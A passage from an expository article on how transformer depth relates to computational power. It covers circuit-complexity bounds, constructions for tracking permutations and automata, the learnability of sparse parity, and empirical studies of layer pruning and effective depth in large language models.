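### Combining shuffles in pairs

Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a model can combine shuffles with each other before it knows the arrangement of the cups. As with the parity of a long window, the block that each position covers can double in length with every layer. For eight tokens, each position then holds the combined effect of these shuffles:

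| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

The layers can be small. We can write a shuffle as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves the cup in place i to place j, and 0s elsewhere. If a is the grid for the earlier shuffle and b is the grid for the later one, the unit ReLU(aᵢⱼ + bⱼₖ − 1) outputs 1 if a cup goes from i through j to k, and 0 otherwise. Combining two shuffles this way takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 hidden units, and erasing the two old grids takes another 50. With hard attention, one head and 53 embedding dimensions per layer, 20 layers can track the cups through a million shuffles.

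More heads reduce the number of layers. With g − 1 heads, a layer can combine g blocks of shuffles at once, but it needs a hidden unit for every path that a cup could take through them, or 5^(g+1) in all:

| Blocks combined per layer | Heads | Hidden units to combine them | Layers for a million shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 125 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 3,125 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 49 million | 6 |
| 100 | 99 | 4 × 10⁷⁰ | 3 |
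| 1,000 | 999 | 5 × 10⁶⁹⁹ | 2 |

If the number of layers stays fixed as N grows, this width grows faster than any power of N. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, the same is true of any other design that Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers. But that assumption doesn't imply that depth must grow as fast as log N. If g is proportional to log N, the width is only a power of N and the number of layers is proportional to log N / log log N.

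### Shortcuts for automata

The cups are a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. Each token acts as a function from states to states, and these functions can be combined in pairs, like the shuffles. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton with Q states on N tokens using depth proportional to log N, embedding dimension proportional to Q and MLP width proportional to Q².

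Many automata need only constant depth. A theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks every automaton down into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. For automata called solvable, the parts are counters and memory units, each of which a single layer can simulate. Automata that track shuffles of up to four objects are all solvable. The depth needed for a solvable automaton is at most proportional to Q² log Q, whatever N is, but the guaranteed MLP width grows doubly exponentially with Q. When a solvable automaton has many states, the logarithmic construction may therefore be far smaller at practical lengths.

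Some automata have much better shortcuts. In one example, a walker on a line of Q cells moves left or right and stays put when it hits a wall. The walker's position depends only on the last wall it touched and its moves since then. Liu and colleagues compute this position with two layers for any Q and N, if the network can also take maxima.

Researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, even when the automaton could produce every ordering of five objects. On the hardest automaton in their main table, accuracy was 8% with one layer, 33% with seven, 97% with 12 and 99.9% with 16. Seven layers would be enough for 100 tokens if the model repeatedly combined them in pairs. Training was also unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

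Liu and colleagues found that these solutions were fragile. For parity, they trained models on sequences in which about half the tokens were 1s, and accuracy fell when that proportion changed. This suggests that the models counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd, which would work poorly for very high or low counts because these were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one token at a time, made no errors in either test. Neither did transformers that learned to output each state and to attend mostly to recent tokens.

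### Chains of lookups

The k-hop task extends the two-hop task to a chain of k induction-head lookups, each starting from the token that the last one found.

Every position can carry out its own first search at the same time, so the searches don't have to run one after another. This first step takes two layers and gives each position a pointer to the place it found. In the next layer, each position follows its pointer and copies the pointer stored there, which leads two hops back. Each further layer doubles the number of hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for any k, with one head per layer and a constant embedding dimension.

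They also trained models with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with k drawn at random from 0 to 16. Four layers did well up to k = 4, five layers up to k = 8, and six layers up to k = 16, as the formula predicts. Many attention patterns in the trained models matched the pointers in the construction.

The lower bound for the k-hop task comes from a model of parallel computing in which many machines, each with a small memory, exchange messages in rounds. These machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell whether N nodes form one cycle or two cycles of half the length. If the conjecture is true, the k-hop task requires depth that grows at least in proportion to log k. The bound also requires that the number of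 heads times the embedding dimension grow more slowly than k, and that k grow as a power of N no higher than √N.

The limit from TC⁰ applies even when width grows as any power of N, but it only shows that depth must grow. The limit from the cycle conjecture also shows how fast depth must grow, though only for narrower models. Sanford and colleagues put no limit on MLP size, so their bound holds however large the MLPs are.

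### Regular languages and connected graphs

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with logarithmic depth can recognise every regular language, under more realistic conditions than Liu and colleagues assumed. Their construction includes residual connections and layer normalisation, needs no special positional encoding, and uses the same weights for every input length. For an input of length N, the model repeats a block of eight layers log₂ N times, rounded up, and then applies nine more layers.

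If the layers can all be different, the number falls to 4⌈log₂ N⌉ + 5. A model with 32 layers, a common depth for models with 7 billion parameters, can then handle strings of 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, but those figures leave out the rounding.)

The same method can determine whether a graph contains a path between two given vertices. The model first records which pairs of vertices are directly connected. In each round, it checks for every pair i and j whether the connections found so far lead from i to some vertex k and from k to j. Each round doubles the path length the model can detect and takes two layers. The total is 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n vertices.

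However, the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, blank tokens that give the model extra positions to compute in. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. The smaller graph already takes about 2 million padding tokens and the larger one would take about 10²⁸, so depth would no longer be the main obstacle. Sanford and colleagues avoid padding by using an embedding dimension that grows like a small power of the graph's size.

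To measure the effect of depth and width in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects, using only the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. For each model size, they recorded the longest prefix n at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate. The results fitted these formulas:

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8  (at width 512)

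n = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7  (with six layers)

Doubling the input length took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven tokens to the length a model could handle. According to these formulas, a model with 24 layers and width 512 can track about 310 shuffles. A six-layer model would need a width of nearly 10¹⁵ to do the same.

The depth formula is based on seven depths from 6 to 24. The width formula is much less certain because it is based on only four widths from 128 to 1,024, and over such a small range, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from a steep power law. Still, extra depth clearly helped more than extra width. Five layers per doubling is far more than necessary, since the hand-built construction above needs only one.

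### Wider models with padding

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that if the number of padding tokens can grow like any power of N, constant-depth transformers with log N bits of precision can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. This is true for both softmax and average-hard attention, whether the embedding dimension is constant or grows like a power of N. Increasing the precision beyond log N bits doesn't let them solve more problems.

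Repeating the layers raises the limit. If the number of repetitions is proportional to log N, the model can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, which allows threshold circuits of depth proportional to log N. TC¹ contains all of NC¹, including the five-cups problem. Researchers have proved these equivalences, but they are again assuming that TC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

Width may still matter without padding. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* conjectures that narrow transformers without padding can't solve every problem in TC⁰, because their attention compares only about N² pairs of positions per layer, while TC⁰ circuits can grow as any fixed power of N.

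### The assumptions and their standing

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove, without unproven assumptions, a lower bound for deeper models. Their prompts describe L functions, which the model has to apply one after another. For any fixed L, a decoder with L layers can do this only if Hdp grows at least like some power of N, but a decoder with one more layer can be exponentially smaller. The theorem allows a shallow model to succeed if its width grows like a high enough power of N, whereas the TC⁰ limit would rule out such a model for the five cups.

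| Lower bound | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five cups need growing depth | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Open |
| Paths in directed graphs need growing depth | TC⁰ ≠ NL | Open, but follows from TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| k hops need depth of order log k | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | Open |
| Composing L functions needs more than L layers or a large width | None | Proved |

NL is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. It contains NC¹, so the assumption about paths is the weaker one.

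AI systems have recently settled many old questions in complexity theory, but apparently not TC⁰ versus NC¹ or the cycle conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their titles concerns either question. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the proof of VP ≠ VNP that followed in November. That proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, with no limit on their depth, so it doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

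The refutation in October of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, doesn't affect any bound in the table. Tracking five cups takes only N simple steps, and the open question is how far they can be done in parallel. A proof that TC⁰ = NC¹ would remove the theoretical obstacle to tracking the cups at constant depth, but the required width could still be an impractically high power of N.

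### Writing down the steps

A model can also carry out more sequential steps by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back, which is known as chain of thought. Each new token passes through all the layers, so the number of steps can grow while the number of layers stays fixed.

For the five cups, two layers are enough if the model writes down the arrangement after each shuffle. Suppose the prompt contains N shuffles followed by a separator. In the first layer, each position after the shuffles attends to the separator, whose position gives N. In the second, it attends to the next shuffle, N places back, and the MLP applies that shuffle to the latest arrangement. This works for any N, but the model has to write one token per shuffle.

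A very short chain of thought doesn't help. If the model writes log₂ N tokens from a vocabulary of fixed size V, there are only N^(log₂ V) possible texts. This is a power of N, so a constant-depth circuit can check all of them at once and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written. The computation therefore stays within TC⁰, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the number of tokens needed for the five-cup problem must grow faster than log N.

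Sanford and colleagues prove a related limit without any assumption. A one-layer model must write at least k tokens to make k hops, unless Hdp is at least of the order of N/k⁶. The factor k⁶ makes this limit weak for large k. For k = 16, it rules out almost no models unless the input has well over 17 million tokens.

### Repeating the same layers

Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. The layers that combine shuffles in pairs differ only in how far they look back, so a single looped layer can replace them all. We can store the distance g in the vector, starting at 1, and use the query (i − g, 1). One extra hidden unit doubles g for the next round. This layer has 54 dimensions and 176 hidden units, and with hard attention it can track the cups through any number of shuffles if it runs log₂ N times. Extra rounds don't change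 the result, because the head then attends only to the start token, which stores a shuffle that does nothing.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that, with padding, looped layers can solve the same problems as an equal number of distinct layers, as long as a simple algorithm can generate the distinct layers' weights. Distinct layers can still store more facts because they have more parameters.

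Each loop passes the whole vector at every position to the next, while each step of a chain of thought adds only one written token, which holds less than 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. This is why a transformer can find paths in a graph with log N loops but probably can't with log N written tokens.

But a long chain of thought can do more than logarithmic depth. If it can write enough tokens, a transformer can simulate any ordinary computer program one step at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that models with logarithmic depth can't evaluate arbitrary circuits described in the prompt unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem with an efficient step-by-step solution also has a very fast parallel one.

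## Does training find the small solutions that exist?

Training often doesn't find the small solutions that exist, and the clearest example is sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k fixed positions are 1. The learner has to work out which positions those are.

A single layer can compute this with one head and k hidden units. If the positional encoding contains a 1 at the k relevant positions and a 0 elsewhere, the head can attend evenly to only those positions. It then returns s/k, where s is the number of 1s among the k bits, and the MLP computes the parity of s with the k-unit formula given earlier. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) constructs a layer with no MLP but k heads and k + 3 embedding dimensions that computes the parity of a k-bit string, and proves that k − 1 heads are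 not enough.

### Why sparse parity is hard to learn

For n = 40 and k = 4, there are 91,390 possible sets of positions. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right one, but that set is still hard to find.

Suppose the correct answer is the parity of bits 3, 8, 21 and 30, and the model computes the parity of bits 3, 8, 21 and 31. Its answer is wrong whenever bits 30 and 31 differ, which is half the time. A model using four wrong positions would also be wrong half the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that accuracy therefore doesn't indicate which positions are right until all of them are. Gradient descent learns from averages over examples, and any algorithm that uses only noisy averages needs on the order of nᵏ such averages to find k relevant bits among n.

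Other methods avoid this search. If all labels are correct, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that even stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn parity in polynomial time. Their hardness theorem applies to models that learn only from averaged gradients.

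Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turned the search cost into a trade-off. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, M the number of examples behind each gradient, and C the number of possible sets. To succeed with probability δ on every sparse parity, gradient descent needs, up to logarithmic factors,

r · T · M > δC/2

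The theorem allows the worst possible errors within the gradient's precision. For 20 relevant bits out of 100, C is 5.4 × 10²⁰. With a million parameters, a million steps and a million examples per gradient, training has a guaranteed chance of success of at most about 0.4%, even though one layer with 20 hidden units can compute any of these parities.

Barak and colleagues show that, at random initial weights, the average gradient still differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. Training amplifies this difference while accuracy stays near 50%, and then accuracy rises suddenly. None of a million training runs succeeded almost immediately, as some would if training were a random search. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a version of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries needs about n^(k−1) examples.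 Each example counts as n queries, so this matches the nᵏ bound.

### What transformers learn in practice

Transformers can learn sparse Boolean functions, which depend on only a few input bits, when the problem is small. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained models with one to six layers on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, with labels that depended on four of the bits. The models generalised perfectly even when 5–20% of the training labels were wrong. As few as 2,500 examples could be enough, but with 1,000 the models only memorised them. When the labels depended on five bits out of 100, a choice with 75 million possibilities, the models never generalised well.

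They also struggled with the parity of all 40 bits. There is only one such function, so the number of candidate sets of size k can't explain this failure. Sensitivity is another possible explanation. The sensitivity of a function at some input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, which is k for sparse parity and n for full parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long inputs, slightly changing weights that produce high sensitivity usually results in a much less sensitive function.

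In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has low sensitivity on some inputs. They conclude that transformers cannot learn any function that lacks such inputs, including parity. This can only apply to long inputs, since Bhattamishra and colleagues' models learned full parity on strings of up to 20 bits.

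A preference for simple functions makes transformers robust to wrong labels, but it can also limit what they learn. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), they often fail to learn certain complex features when the data contain a shortcut.

Parity solutions learned on short strings also fail on longer ones. For example, suppose a model uses the counting method on 20-bit strings, where a head averages the bits and the MLP multiplies the average by 20 to recover the number of 1s. On a 40-bit string with ten 1s, the average is ¼, so the MLP computes 5 instead of 10 and answers "odd". Even with the correct multiplier, an MLP with 20 hidden units would answer "even" for every count above 20, because its parity formula stops alternating there.

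### Breaking the search into steps

Intermediate results make the search much smaller. Suppose four of 40 bits are relevant, and the training data also include the parity of the first two relevant bits and of the first three. Each step then combines two values that are already available. The first step has 780 possible pairs, the second 820 and the third 861, for a total of 2,461 pairs instead of 91,390 sets of four bits.

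Kim and Suzuki proved that transformers can learn parity efficiently from data of this kind. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves similar guarantees for supervised training, where the model learns the steps one after another, and for reinforcement learning, where it learns them all at once. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity with the help of intermediate values and then answer without writing them down.

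Easier examples can serve the same purpose. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates k rearrangements of N objects given in the prompt with k fixed ones that the model has to learn. An attention-only transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do it. For k = 8 and N = 10, it has four layers and an embedding dimension of 480. But if every training example uses all k steps, learning from noisy averages takes a number of examples or computations that grows exponentially with k. Adding examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps makes that growth polynomial, whether the model sees them in order of difficulty or mixed together.

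*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured similar resource requirements with the smallest GPT-2 architecture. The models learned facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and then had to answer questions that required chaining several facts, without writing down the people in between.

| Facts in the chain | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
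|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 1 million | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2 million | 100% |

When the first two relations in every four-fact question were fixed, 20,000 questions were enough again. The need for more data therefore comes mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. Training on shorter chains first considerably reduced the data needed, while mixing short and long chains reduced it only a little.

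### Learning to compose functions

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that has learned some combinations of functions can carry out new ones. Each input was five tokens naming the functions to apply, followed by a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each function replaced every symbol using a fixed one-to-one table. Each of the five function positions had four functions of its own and one that changed nothing, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Some 12-layer models learned to write the string after every function, and others learned to write only the final string.

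The table shows the accuracies Ramesh and colleagues reported over all 3,125 combinations. The last column shows the accuracy we would expect from a model that memorised the combinations in its training data and guessed on the rest, with a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly.

| Combinations in training | Every step written | Only the final string | Memorising and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
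| 50 | 98% | not reported | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | not reported | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | not reported | 66% | 68% |

The models that wrote only the final string apparently learned nothing that carried over to new combinations, although Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per function can do the task directly. But a function stored in one layer can't be applied to the output of a later layer, so a model that has to handle any order needs copies of each function at several depths. A model that writes out each step can reuse a single layer for every function, and a trained one-layer model did generalise this way.

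Direct answers worked better for two functions, one that replaced symbols and one that reordered them. After training on 250 of the 625 combinations, accuracy on all 625 was 99%.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with separate scores for new combinations. With six random replacement tables, direct models scored exactly zero on new sequences of two to six functions, while models that wrote every step were almost perfect. With string operations such as sorting and filtering, different sequences often have the same effect, and the direct models' accuracy depended on this overlap. It was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data and 4% when none did. These models had three layers, but 12-layer models showed similar trends, so a lack of depth is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

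Even when the model wrote out the steps, its accuracy in the same experiments dropped when the number of functions was far from the number used in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to functions appearing in positions and next to neighbours that were rare in the training data.

### Learning to search a graph

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Ma and Sojoudi prove that a small solution exists and that training can complete it. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph with N nodes, followed by a target and a starting node. The model writes a depth-first search, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise going back to the node it came from.

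For a single layer, the product Hdp of the number of heads, embedding dimension and precision must grow at least as fast as N². This follows from the communication argument used for induction heads. On a graph with many edges, the targets can encode about N² bits, and the layer must be able to retrieve any one of them once the input identifies which edge starts at the current node.

With two layers, an Hdp of order N log N is enough. In the first layer, each edge's target position copies the source from the position before it. In the second layer, one head adds up the neighbours of the current node and subtracts the visited nodes. Another head points back to the previous node with a lower score, so the search backtracks only when no unvisited neighbour is left. For 1,000 nodes, Hdp falls from about a million to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

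More layers let the model look further ahead. With k ≥ 3 layers and no causal mask, it can prioritize neighbours that lead to the target within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) moves, which is 2 moves for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. Looking further ahead does not by itself guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

The result on training covers only the two-layer model. The first layer and the second layer's value and output matrices are fixed, so training adjusts only the matrices that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. The training data come from a single graph, a short chain leading to a node with several dead ends, with its nodes renumbered at random. The model still learns to search every directed graph with N nodes, and its loss approaches zero, if the initial weights are small and suitably chosen. If all these weights start out equal, the head that backtracks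 may never become active.

Ma and Sojoudi checked this on 300 random graphs with 16 nodes. The model eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test situations. It was slowest to learn the situations where the current node has an edge back to the previous node, because the head that moves forward then also gives some score to going back. The proof shows that gradient descent can find the right attention pattern once the rest of the mechanism exists. It is still unknown whether gradient descent would find the whole mechanism from random weights.

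### Why larger models can be easier to train

A model with spare units has more chances to start near a solution. Suppose each hidden unit initially reads 10 of 40 bits, chosen at random. The chance that these include all four relevant bits is about 1 in 435. A network with four units, the minimum for this parity, will rarely contain such a unit, but a network with 1,000 units will contain about two. Edelman and colleagues show that such a unit also needs far fewer examples, on the order of 10³ instead of 40³, because it has fewer irrelevant bits to rule out.

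They tested this idea in about 200,000 training runs on MLPs with 10 to 100,000 hidden units. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps, even though they had far more capacity to memorise. Barak and colleagues likewise found that MLPs with the minimum width learned sparse parity less reliably. These narrow networks needed batches of at least 16 examples, while wider ones also learned from one example at a time.

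These results concern width, and the evidence on depth is more mixed. Some automata needed 12 to 16 layers in training although seven would have been enough, which suggests that spare layers can help too. But Bhattamishra and colleagues found that deeper transformers sometimes memorised sparse parity data when trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

If most units only help training find a solution, it should be possible to remove them afterwards. Edelman and colleagues pruned some of their trained networks as further evidence that a few units perform the computation. Frankle and Carbin had proposed this idea in 2018 as the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained image classifiers, removed most of the weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The smaller networks often matched the full ones, but usually did worse when trained from new random values. They were therefore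 large enough to learn the task, but depended on favourable initial values that the large networks had helped to find.

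## How many of their layers do large language models use?

Large language models use nearly all their layers when predicting the next token, but the later ones mostly adjust a prediction that earlier layers have prepared. The common claim that half the layers are unnecessary can mean several things:

- A layer is removable if the trained model still performs well without it.
- A layer is idle if it has no effect on the output.
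- A layer is replaceable if a shallower model, trained from scratch, would do as well.

A layer can contribute to a model's predictions even if the model works almost as well without it. Suppose ten layers each raise the score of the right token by 1, relative to the only other candidate. The softmax then gives the right token a probability of 99.995%. Removing any four of the layers lowers this only to 99.75%. A layer that can be removed after training may also have been needed during training to find good weights for the other layers.

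### Removing half the layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual sum, so if a layer is deleted, the vector passes to the next layer unchanged. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angle between the vector entering a block of layers and the vector leaving it. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, then trained the model briefly to repair the damage.

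They tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Accuracy hardly changed as they removed more layers, until it suddenly fell to the 25% expected from guessing. This happened after they removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The layers that mattered least were usually deep in the network, but the last layer was essential.

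Other measures worsened after far fewer layers were removed. Next-token prediction loss rose steadily as layers were removed. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are more important for stored knowledge and deep layers for reasoning.

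### What multiple-choice tests miss

Which layers seem to matter can depend on how answers are scored, even on the same questions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities assigned to the answer options, only the first few layers mattered much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also lowered accuracy sharply. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise found that pruned models often failed to generate answers they could still pick from a list.

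Small errors add up over long answers. If pruning lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of getting 100 tokens right falls from 90% to 37%. But pruning also harms calculations whose answer is a single token. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B could lower accuracy substantially. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing one particular layer caused many unbalanced brackets in code.

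They also removed 25% of the layers from three models and retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the original models. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy:

| Model | Original accuracy on GSM8K | Best after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

After retraining on more general data, Llama kept about 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63% on tests that required generating text. Shrestha and colleagues used far less data and computing power than the original training, so they do not claim that full recovery is impossible. However, a publicly released model with half its layers removed still had a large deficit on GSM8K after retraining on about 94 billion tokens.

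### Attention and MLPs

Removing attention steps harms a model much less than removing MLPs. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, removed half the attention steps from LLaMA-3-70B. The model ran 43.4% faster and its performance dropped by only 1.8%, whereas removing MLPs severely reduced performance. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) had reported a similar difference in Llama 2 models.

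LLaMA-3-70B has 80 layers, so it still had 40 rounds of attention after this pruning. Most of the hand-built constructions for individual tasks need only two or three rounds. An average score can also hide large losses on particular tasks. Song and colleagues found individual heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points.

### How much a layer changes its input

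A late layer can add a vector as long as an early layer's and still appear to do little when judged by the angle between its input and output. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to the sum so far. The fifth vector turns the sum by 27 degrees, but the 65th turns it by only 7 degrees.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) makes a similar point. By its measure, models with 32 to 64 layers have an effective depth between 1.15 and 2.30. Accumulation in the residual sum alone would make this number small relative to the number of layers, so the result is not direct evidence that models underuse their depth. However, all 16 models tested scored lower than reference calculations with updates of the same size, so update size doesn't fully explain the low values.

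Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that in Llama 3.1 70B the size of each layer's contribution, relative to the vector it received, dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again in the last few layers. Simple accumulation wouldn't produce this pattern. Layers shortly before the middle tended to cancel part of the existing vector, while later layers tended to strengthen it. Most of these measurements used only ten GSM8K problems.

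The architecture affects this pattern. *DepthBench* (2026) compares models with different residual connections and reports that deep layers became increasingly similar in some designs but stayed distinct in others, such as hyper-connections.

### Which layers later tokens depend on

To find out which results a model reuses, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at every position up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the computation at those tokens considerably, but skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top.

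The structure of a transformer explains part of this. The output of layer 70 can affect later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80, and the output of layer 80 can affect them only through the token that the model writes. But this doesn't explain why the influence drops so early, with half the layers still to come.

The layers in the second half still affect the current prediction. Skipping them at the current position changed the prediction there about as much as skipping earlier layers did, but it changed the contributions of subsequent layers much less. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction separately instead of building on one another's results. This fits the example of the ten layers that each raise the right token's score.

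### Predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and adds a constant vector, both trained separately for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one. It can therefore find information that is present but not yet in the form that the output matrix requires.

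Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens, which is trained to match a model's final prediction using the vector at an earlier layer, to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the end. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions, a process the researchers call "guess-then-refine". But because of its training, the lens will tend to produce common tokens whenever a vector contains little information about the next one. The early guesses may therefore reflect what the lens can extract rather than a step that the model relies on.

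They also found two stages in how the model answers multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the network, the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the ranking, and the later layers then chose between them. To test this without the lens, the researchers took a vector from a "positive or negative" question and inserted it into the model as it answered a lettered question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it into a later one.

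Late layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report that on one task the logit lens read the right answer from intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time, but the model's final accuracy was 10%. They suspect that the prompt format was unsuited to the model.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to turn such measurements into a single number. They used three definitions of effective depth:

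- **Direction:** the layer where contributions change from cancelling the existing vector to strengthening it.
- **Divergence:** the layer where the difference between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
- **Overlap:** the layer where more than 30% of the five most likely tokens match the final five.

For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the results were:

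| Parameters | Layers | Direction | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 33 | 42 | 46 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 47 | 59 | 61 |

The models use roughly 70–75% of their layers at every size by the first definition, and up to 96% by the third. Hu and colleagues take the first result as evidence that larger models contain more underused layers. The definitions measure different things, and a layer past all three points can still affect the output. Hu and colleagues call the two logit-lens measures somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence measure gave 2 layers on GSM8K and 25 on a set of competition problems.

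### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in successive steps within one forward pass, harder problems should depend more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in maths problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that chain several facts. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, they erased the vector of one token at a time. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens stayed important until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation didn't use later layers.

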